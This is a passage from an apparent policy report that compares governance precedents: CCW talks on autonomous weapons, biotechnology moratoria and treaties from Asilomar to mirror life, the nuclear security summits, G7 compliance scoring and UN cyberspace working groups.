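The argument for staying in the forum is that its agreements are more likely to bind the major military powers. Singapore's delegate said in September that a treaty will hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons do not join it. The laser and mine protocols bind the United States, Russia and China, while the landmine and cluster munitions treaties bind none of them. South Africa and South Korea warned that competing sets of rules would deepen divisions. The 2011 talks on cluster munitions support their concern, because members of the stronger treaty blocked a limit on the largest stocks.

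Those who would leave the CCW argue that including everyone limits what it can achieve. Its laser protocol banned blinding weapons that the major powers hardly wanted, while its amended mine protocol let them keep the landmines they did want. CCW members have not adopted a new protocol since the one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. In 2024 they could not agree on their own rules of procedure, and in 2025 their annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The Ottawa and Oslo processes, which ran outside the CCW, took 14 and 22 months respectively from the first meeting to the signing ceremony. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that states should start negotiations wherever they can and not let objectors block them.

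Whether an outside ban or a CCW protocol would remove more autonomous weapons depends on how the ban affects states that stay out and how much the protocol prohibits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the states willing to join an outside ban would own 10 of every 100 autonomous weapons, and the powers staying out would own the other 90. A complete ban would remove 10 weapons. A CCW protocol that every state accepted, but that prohibited only one weapon in ten, would also remove 10. If stigma from the ban led the other powers to give up a fifth of their weapons, the ban would remove 28. If the CCW protocol only repeated existing law, it would remove none.

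Shaming governments over landmines and cluster munitions has had encouraging results in peacetime and much less encouraging ones in war. Shame would probably work less well against autonomous weapons, because armed forces expect more from them and an outsider cannot tell from a wreck or a crater whether a human chose the target. A treaty made outside the CCW would therefore reach few of the weapons that matter most. A CCW protocol might require little of the states that own those weapons, since the cuts of September 2026 suggest that the powers will accept little beyond what they think the law already requires.

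The choice between the CCW and outside talks is less stark than the debate suggests, because governments can use one to put pressure on the other. The CCW's reversal on cluster munitions in 2007 is the best evidence that this works. A credible plan for outside talks could make the United States and Russia more willing to accept a CCW protocol, if only to keep some control over the rules. Unlike the negotiators of 1996, an outside conference would also have a draft to start from, the chair's text, which most CCW members already consider a good enough basis.

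A third route is Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots explains that any party can propose a conference on a new protocol, and the UN must convene one if a majority of the parties agree. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and 70 have already said they are ready to negotiate. All states could attend, including those outside the CCW, and no single government could stop the conference from opening. Panama raised the idea in September, and a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore lists it among the options.

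The difficulty would come in adopting the final text. Article 8 requires a conference to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. The United States or Russia could therefore argue that they keep their veto. Supporters would have to contest that reading or take the finished draft to the General Assembly, as governments did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Some of the 70 might be unwilling to do either, since being ready to negotiate inside the CCW does not commit a government to overriding the CCW's most powerful members.

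## Biotechnology: scientists' conferences, declarations and biosafety treaties

Several well-known limits on biotechnology began with scientists who worried about their own work. Researchers usually notice a new danger before diplomats do, and a few dozen laboratories can stop an experiment without waiting for a treaty. But only governments can fine or imprison a scientist who carries on, and they must first agree on what to forbid. They have disagreed about that for both human cloning and modified crops.

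### Asilomar: from a voluntary pause to a condition of funding

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Bacteria that take up this *recombinant DNA* copy it when they divide. Some researchers feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In April 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, met to consider this risk. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

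In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not naturally have, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that nobody reported a violation.

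The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists from several countries attended, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists, all by invitation. The organisers kept biological weapons and genetic changes to human beings off the agenda. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had started Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme, about two years earlier.

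A large majority agreed to replace the moratorium with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and for riskier work scientists had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 NIH turned this advice into detailed rules for the research it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, and companies promised to follow them voluntarily. An institution that broke the rules could lose its grants. In 1981 NIH penalised Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without approval.

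NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments. Tests had shown that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in people. NIH scientists had also found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus. Scientists had lobbied hard against bills in Congress that would have made the rules law, and businesses had started to invest in the technique.

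Historians disagree about how much the evidence mattered. Susan Wright has argued that the scientists who declared the work safe had an interest in that conclusion. She argues that they reached it by asking only whether one weakened strain could start an epidemic, which left out other organisms and the health of laboratory workers. Benjamin Hurlbut objects more to the precedent. In his view, later governments learned from Asilomar to let scientists decide which risks count and to involve the public only afterwards.

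The scientists went from a first warning to enforceable rules in 23 months, an impressive speed that admirers contrast with the 12 years it took to draft the Chemical Weapons Convention. Conditions were unusually favourable, however, because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, hardly any company had a stake in it, and a delay of some months did little harm. Fifty years without a known epidemic from recombinant bacteria supports the decision to relax the rules more than it supports the pause, because if the danger was always small, the pause prevented very little. The scientists could not have known in 1974 whether the danger was small, so their caution may still have been wise.

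### Human cloning: why governments could not ban what they all opposed

Herzog and Parson compared twelve historical moratoria as possible models for climate engineering, and sorted them into those that manage a risk, those that grow out of a conflict of principle, and those used for bargaining. Asilomar belongs to the first kind, because experiments could show whether the bacteria were dangerous. The United Nations dispute over human cloning was a conflict of principle that no experiment could have settled.

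In human reproductive cloning, a scientist would move the nucleus of a body cell into an egg without a nucleus, let an embryo develop and implant it in a womb. In research cloning, the scientist instead takes stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and a committee open to all UN members took up the subject the next year. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, all member states agreed at least that reproductive cloning should be banned.

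France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning first and deal with research cloning later. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning both together. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter for two years, and the Assembly then shortened the delay to one year. A year later neither camp could get enough support for its draft, and delegates settled for a declaration.

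The reason is easiest to see from how each camp seems to have ranked the possible outcomes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents of research cloning** | Ban on all cloning | No treaty | Ban on reproductive cloning only |
| **Supporters of research cloning** | Ban on reproductive cloning only | No treaty | Ban on all cloning |

Governments that opposed research cloning ranked the narrow ban last because it would have implied that making embryos for research was acceptable. They objected most that it would have let scientists create cloned embryos on condition that they never allowed the embryos to develop. Having no treaty was the only outcome that neither camp ranked last.

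Crootof lists a narrow, clear scope among the traits that help a ban succeed. This usually makes sense, because each extra prohibition gives some government another reason to refuse. But at the UN the narrow ban failed because many governments saw it as permission for everything it left out. Supporters of the cluster munitions treaty rejected the weaker protocol of 2011 for similar reasons. A negotiator who proposes to start with the part that everyone accepts needs to know whether anyone would prefer no agreement to a partial one.

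The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). It asks governments to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government can read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", which covers all cloning, or "to the extent that", which lets it decide that research cloning is compatible with dignity.

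The 84 states that voted for the cloning declaration were 44 percent of the UN's 191 members, but C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human…*, from an American campaign group, celebrated a "historic pro-life victory" and quoted Costa Rica's ambassador on the declaration's majority support. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reported that all the Islamic states abstained in the February committee vote, and that opponents said afterwards that so divided a result carried little political weight.

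They were largely right. Britain said the declaration would make no difference to its research, and scientists in Newcastle announced a cloned embryo two months later. No one has yet produced a verified human clone, but the declaration probably had little to do with that, since cloning often fails or harms the young in other mammals and many countries had already outlawed it. The dispute became much less urgent after 2006, when Japanese researchers found a way to make cells much like embryonic stem cells without using an embryo. The narrow treaty might have met less resistance if the talks had begun five years later.

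### The Oviedo Convention: agreement by leaving a word undefined

The Council of Europe, a body of 46 states separate from the European Union, produced a binding ban on reproductive cloning. Its convention on human rights and biomedicine opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997, two months after the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. A protocol to the convention in January 1998 prohibited creating a human being genetically identical to another.

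The protocol's drafters avoided the dispute that later defeated the UN talks by letting each country define "human being" in its own law. The Netherlands declared that it took the phrase to mean someone who has been born. A country that regards an embryo as a human being can read the same sentence as also banning research cloning. This ambiguity is less awkward than the one in the UN declaration, because the protocol forbids cloning a baby on every reading.

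The convention itself was less flexible. Article 18 forbids members to create embryos for research, which is one reason Britain never signed. Germany did not sign either, because many Germans thought the convention too permissive, especially about research on people who cannot consent. About thirty of the 46 members are parties. Italy's parliament approved ratification in 2001, but the government never deposited the instrument, so Italy is still not bound. States outside Europe that helped draft the convention, such as the United States, Canada and Japan, could have joined but did not.

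Members must provide penalties in their own law, and no inspectors check that they comply. A country like France, which had passed strict bioethics laws in 1994, had to change little to join. The convention is therefore likely to have the most effect where it requires countries to pass new laws, or makes it harder for later governments to loosen existing ones.

### Genome editing: three summits and three children

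Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention also forbids genetic changes meant to pass to a person's descendants. Such *heritable genome editing* was a remote prospect in 1997, but became much less so after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 a UNESCO committee recommended nearly the same limit worldwide, allowing changes to the genome to prevent or treat disease, but "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015).

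The American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos intended for pregnancy until the method was safe and society broadly agreed, but they did not propose a ban. A 2017 report by the American academies was more permissive and set out conditions under which clinical trials might be acceptable.

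Just before the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos that became twin girls, trying to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born in 2019. The summit's organisers condemned the experiment, but in the same statement called for a responsible path towards clinical trials. In March 2019 a group of prominent scientists, including some of CRISPR's pioneers, instead proposed that governments adopt a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years.

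China's 2003 guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

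By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and researchers who surveyed national policies found none that expressly allowed it without restriction. The United States has no outright ban, but since the end of 2015 Congress has used the annual budget to stop the country's drug regulator from considering any application for a trial.

The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". Three professional and industry groups for cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. But that October the start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether scientists could edit embryos safely.

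One scientist is known to have broken the norm. The summits did not stop him, and colleagues in China and the United States who knew of his plans did not raise the alarm publicly. The reaction to his work showed that the norm had wide support, but for the children, the failure that mattered was the lack of a law with a penalty. China has since introduced one. We cannot know how many other scientists held back because of the summits, since they also had to consider their reputations and the difficulty and risk of editing embryos.

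### Modified crops and gene drives: a treaty without the main exporters

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers genetically modified living organisms. It belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting nature that nearly every state except the United States has joined. Before a company first ships modified seeds to a member of the protocol for planting, the importing government must receive information about the risks and give its consent. It may refuse even if scientists are not certain that the seeds would do harm.

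Talks on a biosafety treaty collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Six exporting countries, the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, feared that importers would use precaution as an excuse to protect their own farmers. In Montreal in January 2000, they obtained much looser rules for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. Exporters need only state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

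More than 170 states have joined the Cartagena Protocol, including Brazil and India, which are among the largest growers of modified crops. Uruguay is the only member of the exporting group to have joined. The United States could not join without first ratifying the parent convention. The exporters that stayed out had good reasons. Unlike the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Cartagena Protocol does not bar trade with outsiders, so joining would bring new duties without opening any market. Staying out also had legal value. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's delays in approving modified crops, a World Trade Organization panel in 2006 declined to take the protocol into account because it did not bind all the governments concerned.

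But the protocol affects more countries than its members. An Argentine company that sells seeds to a country with rules based on the protocol must follow those rules whether or not Argentina is a party. The protocol has probably made the most difference to poorer importing countries that had no biosafety laws before. The European Union, by contrast, would have restricted genetically modified crops even without the protocol.

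Requiring a country's consent to a shipment does little to control an organism that can cross borders by itself. A *gene drive* is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half, so it can spread even if it doesn't benefit the animal. If 1 percent of the gene copies in a mosquito population carried an ideal drive that did the insects no harm, more than 90 percent would carry it after eight generations, while an ordinary gene would stay at about 1 percent. Researchers hope to use gene drives to wipe out or alter the mosquitoes that spread malaria. In principle, a single country could do this across a whole continent, even if its neighbours objected.

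Members of the biodiversity convention have issued advice on synthetic life and gene drives. In 2010, after American scientists had made a bacterium with a synthetic genome, a Philippine delegate asked that no synthetic life be released until open scientific assessments had taken place, and a campaigner already spoke of a "de facto moratorium", according to Global Issues' *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010). The members urged precaution that October. In 2018 they rejected calls for a moratorium on gene drives, but agreed that governments should consider a release only after a case-specific risk assessment and, "where appropriate", with the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities. Both campaigners and researchers welcomed the text, which suggests that it left much open.

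The 2026 conference, held in Yerevan in October, adopted nearly 50 decisions, including ones on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a detailed account of the key outcomes, has no section on either subject, so the conference probably adopted no new prohibition. The main dispute was over money. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Green party, judged more generally in *CBD-COP17* (2026) that delegates had weakened the stronger commitments.

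National governments have been more decisive. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military rulers shut down a project that was working towards gene drives in mosquitoes. As an early step, the project had released modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. The convention's decisions did not require the shutdown, and the government did not need anyone's agreement to order it.

### Mirror life: a warning before the technology exists

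Many of the molecules in living things can take left-handed or right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Its amino acids are almost all left-handed and its sugars right-handed. *Mirror life*, which does not exist, would be an organism made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create it unless compelling new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards creating it.

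WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems might miss mirror bacteria, because they recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might miss them too. Most antibiotics would fail for the same reason, and even if doctors found drugs for people, nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. A shortage of nutrients of the right handedness would limit mirror bacteria, but the scientists think the bacteria could live on nutrients with no handedness.

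The expected benefits are small by comparison. Mirror bacteria could produce mirror molecules for medicines that the body breaks down slowly, but chemists can already make such molecules without a living cell. WHO estimates that mirror life is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years.

The creation of mirror life should in some ways be easier to prevent than an arms race. In Barrett's example of a hundred states, each did better by developing the technology while the others held back, but a government that believed the warning about mirror life would gain nothing from being the only one to ignore it. Prevention could still fail because of a single mistaken laboratory. If fifty laboratories could make a mirror bacterium, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe, the chance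 that at least one would go ahead would be about 64 percent. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, add that a government might also want it as a weapon, wrongly believing it could control it. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid that, but not peaceful research with the same result.

Scientists have responded by holding meetings. The Institut Pasteur held one in Paris in June 2025, and others followed in Manchester and Washington. The US National Academies published the proceedings of their own workshop in 2026. The number of meetings may make the concern look more widespread than it is, because one organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, is behind many of them. It asked for the National Academies workshop and helped pay for the one described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror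 Life'*. It also provides staff for a policy group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is the closest thing so far to a negotiation on mirror life. It lists 34 members besides the chairs. Six work at institutions in mainland China, and another, Rose Gottemoeller, led the American team that negotiated New START. The members take part as individuals and will recommend where governments should set limits. Carnegie (2025) had earlier proposed starting with a code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation.

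The hardest part will again be deciding what a rule should cover. Nobody at these meetings argues for making a mirror bacterium, but chemists want to keep making mirror molecules. According to the Government Office for Science (2025), a British government roundtable in January 2025 asked for a clear line between components and anything that can copy itself, because a ban on all such research could end useful work on medicines. But a laboratory could assemble many harmless components until it was only a short step from something that can copy itself. Some scientists would therefore draw the line earlier, at the mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine that builds a cell's proteins. This disagreement looks easier to settle than the one over cloning, because it concerns where the danger begins, and no camp has yet said that it would prefer no rule to a narrow one.

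The United States has acted first, with a policy that bars federal agencies from funding research that makes dangerous biological agents more harmful (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, and according to another footnote, reaching every American funder would take a new law. No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

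The same policy bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and the Chinese article names China among them. Kalra and colleagues advise Washington to do almost the opposite on this subject by approaching China first, working in the open and avoiding anything that looks like a contest between blocs. American and Chinese scientists can still meet without shared grants, as the Carnegie group does. But the policy makes joint research on the risks harder, and such research would be one of the easiest ways to persuade each side that the other is not building a mirror organism.

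### Scientists' norms and governments' rules compared

| | Adoption | Participation | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asilomar** | Yes, then funding rules | No formal membership | No reported violation of the pause | Probably small |
| **UN cloning declaration** | Yes, in place of a treaty | 84 of 191 states in favour | Britain and others openly went their own way | Little sign of any |
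| **Oviedo Convention** | Yes | About 30 of 46 members | No outside inspection | Greatest where laws were weak |
| **Genome-editing summits** | Statements only | No formal membership | One known offender | Real but unmeasurable, mainly through later laws |
| **Cartagena Protocol** | Yes | Over 170 states, few large exporters | Uneven, especially in sharing information | New biosafety laws in poorer countries |
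| **Gene drive decisions** | Yes, not binding | Nearly all states except the US | No known release in the wild | Unclear, since the technology is not ready |
| **Mirror life** | No agreement, one national funding ban | One government | Too early | Too early |

Participation is a better measure of success for treaties than for scientists' norms, which nobody signs. For norms, it matters more whether a funder or government adopts them, as NIH did after Asilomar. Something similar happened in 2012, when flu researchers paused experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* traces a series of American policies on dangerous pathogens that followed the pause. In the case of genome editing, China added a criminal penalty only after gene-edited children had been born.

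Funding conditions work quickly because a government needs no foreign consent to change them, but they bind only the institutions it funds. In 1976 they did not cover a handful of young companies. A start-up with $30 million from investors has no federal grant to lose, and under the policy of July 2026 institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to apply equivalent oversight. A ban on creating mirror life that relied on grant conditions alone would not cover laboratories that had already chosen to work without grants.

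## Summits and working groups that aimed at commitments rather than a new treaty: nuclear security, the G7 and G20, and cyberspace

The organisers of some international meetings ask governments for political commitments instead of a treaty. Governments commit either to follow common principles or to take steps at home that need no other country's consent, such as setting conditions for research grants or removing bomb material from their own reactors. The hosts of the AI summits since 2023 have borrowed much of this method, which was already used in nuclear security, economic policy and cyberspace.

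### Nuclear security: pledges in front of other leaders

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called for securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The aim was to stop terrorists from stealing highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which they could not make themselves. Leaders held summits on nuclear security in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Forty-seven countries attended the first summit, and 53 took part in the series.

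At each nuclear security summit, the participants agreed on a communiqué by consensus. Laura Holgate, who prepared the summits for the United States, recalls in an essay that these texts contained "several caveats and constraints" (in Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, *The Nuclear Security Summits*, 2018). The hosts also asked each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific step that the country would take or had recently completed. From 2012, groups of countries added joint pledges called "gift baskets". These groups had between three and 35 members, and nobody outside a group could block its pledge. Between summits, a senior official from each country, known as a sherpa, worked on the texts and prepared the country's leader.

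Governments had carried out roughly 60 percent of the 2010 pledges after one year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) report in *The Nuclear Security Summit* that the figure was over 90 percent by the Seoul summit. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counts more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits and reports that governments had implemented over three-quarters of them. Kutchesfahani and colleagues later counted more than 935 pledges at all four summits, but did not calculate how many of them governments had kept. Their country lists include hosting workshops and starting master's courses, which helps to explain the larger total.

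These rates probably overstate how well the method worked. A government could fulfil a pledge by announcing something it had just finished, and most of the information came from the governments' own progress reports. The White House was also judging its own project.

The removal of nuclear material is better evidence, because it is clear whether a reactor site still has its uranium. Cann and colleagues put the amount recovered or eliminated at more than 1,500 kilograms in six years. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe a fall from more than 50 countries to 22, but much of that came before the summits.

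The White House estimated that the world had about 2,000 tonnes of such material, so 1,500 kilograms is less than 0.1% of the total. But the number of sites matters more than the total weight for preventing theft, because a thief needs only enough for one bomb. According to the White House, governments removed or diluted material at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries.

Governments had planned many of these removals for years, and Cann and colleagues credit the summits with speeding them up. The speed sometimes mattered. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, about four bombs' worth, and shipped out the last of it in 2012. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and war began in the east of the country, so a removal planned for that year might never have happened.

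The summits also helped an existing treaty. A 2005 amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material extended it from international transport to storage and use at home, but too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect until May 2016. In a rough comparison based on figures in Kutchesfahani and colleagues, 30 of the 35 summit participants that had not ratified by April 2010 had done so by 2018, or 86 percent. Over the same years, 52 other countries ratified, about 42 percent of those that had not already done so. The summits probably account for part of the difference, but the Americans had invited many countries because they had nuclear material or reactors, which gave them more reason to ratify anyway.

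Most of the world's nuclear material stayed outside these efforts. Brookings cites researcher Miles Pomper's estimate that 83 percent of it is military and under no international security standards. Russia owns one of the two largest stocks. It had shut down a plutonium-producing reactor in the week of the first summit, but by 2016 its relations with the West had collapsed, and it was the only one of the 53 invited countries to decline. The others could proceed without Russia's agreement, which would have been impossible if Russia had taken part under a consensus rule, but they could not do anything about Russian material.

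### What survived after 2016

The leaders agreed to end the series after the fourth summit, partly because of what Holgate calls "summit fatigue". They approved action plans for five bodies that already worked on the subject, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol. The sherpas continued to meet as a Contact Group, open to any country. Its tasks included assessing whether governments kept their pledges (Obama administration, 2016).

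The practice of making pledges ended with the move to the IAEA. American diplomats spent months asking ministers to bring new commitments to their December 2016 meeting there, but few did. Two years after the last summit, Holgate wrote that momentum had slowed and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. Her criticism is more convincing than the praise in official accounts because she had helped run the process and had good reason to defend it.

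Steps that countries had already completed lasted better: the uranium removed from Ukraine was not returned, the amended convention remained in force, and about three dozen countries had passed or updated laws. One gift basket, in which 35 countries promised to write the IAEA's voluntary security recommendations into their national rules, also lasted. The agency published the pledge as a circular in 2014 so that any state could join, and China and India did so in 2016. Holgate reports little movement after that. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* records the view of officials and experts from a long-running dialogue that the remaining patchwork of voluntary mechanisms was "inadequate".

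### The G7 and G20: what an 80 percent score means

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) meet every year with the European Union. Since 1996, researchers and students at the University of Toronto have published annual reports on whether the members keep their summit promises. They choose some of the promises and give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, or −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. They convert the average to a percentage, with +1 equal to 100 percent, 0 to 50 percent and −1 to 0 percent.

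The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made at the summit in Canada. The average compliance score was +0.61, or 80 percent, compared with final scores of 90 to 96 percent for the previous four summits.

The 80 percent score gives half credit for partial compliance, so it is higher than the share of promises that members fully kept. Of the 160 individual scores (20 promises for each of eight members), 106 (66 percent) were for full compliance, 45 (28 percent) for partial compliance and nine (6 percent) for failure.

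The wording of the promises matters even more. One promise was to "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East", and the leaders scored 81 percent on it. Every member got full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology and for being determined to improve border enforcement, both of which governments had plenty of reason to do without a summit. The lowest score, 31 percent, was for a promise to produce something definite, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with a set of minimum criteria, and no member fully complied. If the leaders had left the roadmap out of their declaration, their average would have risen to 83 percent.

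Downs, Rocke and Barsoom saw the same problem in treaties, where shallow promises produce high compliance. The problem also makes the drop in scores from 92 percent in 2024 to 80 percent in 2025 hard to interpret, because governments may have become less reliable or the researchers may have picked harder promises. The scores do not measure the summits' effect, because a member gets credit for acting after a summit whether or not the summit was the reason.

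The group also publishes an interim score about halfway through the year. In each of the last five cycles, according to the G7 Research Group and the final reports, the final score was four to six percentage points higher than the interim one. Some promises take longer than six months to fulfil. France's score rose by 13 points while it was preparing to host the 2026 summit, but Germany's and Italy's rose by just as much, so France's rise doesn't necessarily show that hosts try harder. Canada, the host in 2025, came second to the European Union with 93 percent. But a host also shapes the agenda and can choose subjects on which it already plans to act.

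John Kirton, who directs the Toronto group, and several colleagues have linked higher compliance scores to meetings of the ministers responsible for the same subject, and to promises that name the international organisation working on it. The findings have varied from study to study, and the link with ministerial meetings may not be causal, because leaders may well arrange them on the subjects they care about most. By the same method, the G20, which adds China, India, Russia and other large economies, averages about 70 percent. That is lower than the G7's usual score, as one would expect, since the G20 includes more rivals and some governments with less money.

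### Cyberspace: eight groups and eleven norms

Russia first raised the military use of information technology at the UN in 1998. It has wanted a treaty for much of the time since, while Western governments have argued that existing international law is enough. UN members have therefore spent two decades in working groups, trying to agree on how states should behave.

| Years | Who took part | Result |
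|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 experts | No agreed report |
| 2009–2010 | 15 experts | A first, short report |
| 2012–2013 | 15 experts | International law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–2015 | 20 experts | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 experts | No agreed report |
| 2019–2021 | 25 experts | More detail on the norms |
| 2019–2021 | All UN members | All states endorse the earlier results |
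| 2021–2025 | All UN members | A contact directory and a permanent forum |

Samuel (2025) attributes the first group's failure to disagreement among the Security Council's permanent members and a lack of wider interest. Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) recounts that the breakthrough came in 2013, when the experts agreed that international law, "and in particular the UN Charter", applies to what states do with computers.

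Under three of the eleven norms of 2015, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks. Most of the other norms encourage states to cooperate, for instance by sharing information about security flaws.

In 2017 the experts could not agree on how international law applies. The United States and its allies wanted the report to mention self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war. Cuba objected that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China had similar reservations. The following year the General Assembly set up two groups. Russia's proposal for a group open to all members passed by 119 votes to 46, and the United States' proposal for a new group of experts passed by 138 to 12. At least 64 states must have voted for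 both, so many governments evidently cared more about keeping the talks going than about which power ran them.

Both groups reached consensus in 2021, and a second open group met from December 2021 to July 2025. UNIDIR has published a detailed study of the second open group, *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026). The editors' *Introduction* reports 11 sessions, 3,210 statements and more than 279 hours of recordings. Their *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* credits the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, with a step-by-step approach. Gafoor sent delegations questions before each session so that they arrived with answers to the same points. The UN secretariat wrote technical papers at delegations' request, and diplomats practised using the new directory of contacts for governments to call during an incident. UNIDIR ran some of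 the training itself, so it is not a neutral judge of how much UN support helped.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli also say the group did not achieve more because some governments wanted new rules while others wanted to carry out the existing ones first, wars made the talks harder, and many delegations were wary of anything that might touch on sovereignty. The delegations left the hardest subjects to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed in late 2025. Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that campaigns on digital rights, called the new forum a major achievement but asked what governments had given up to get it.

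The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with two week-long meetings a year and a review conference at the end, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). At its first session, in March 2026, delegates argued mainly about procedure. Russia questioned how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated. Russia, Iran, China and others also insisted that members approve the leaders of two smaller thematic groups by consensus, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. By July López had appointed the leaders, one pair from Australia and Egypt and another from Malaysia and the Netherlands, though Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected to how López had chosen them. Delegates also adopted an agenda, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The thematic groups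 were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### Agreed text and actual conduct

Six of the eight groups agreed on a substantive report, but the agreement has been less solid than this record suggests. All UN members accepted in 2021 that international law applies in cyberspace, yet DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, names eleven states, including Russia, China and Iran, that kept questioning this in the next group. Khotcholava (2026) notes in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states had published their view of what the law requires by October 2026, and it is hard to accuse a government of inconsistency if it has never said which operations it considers illegal.

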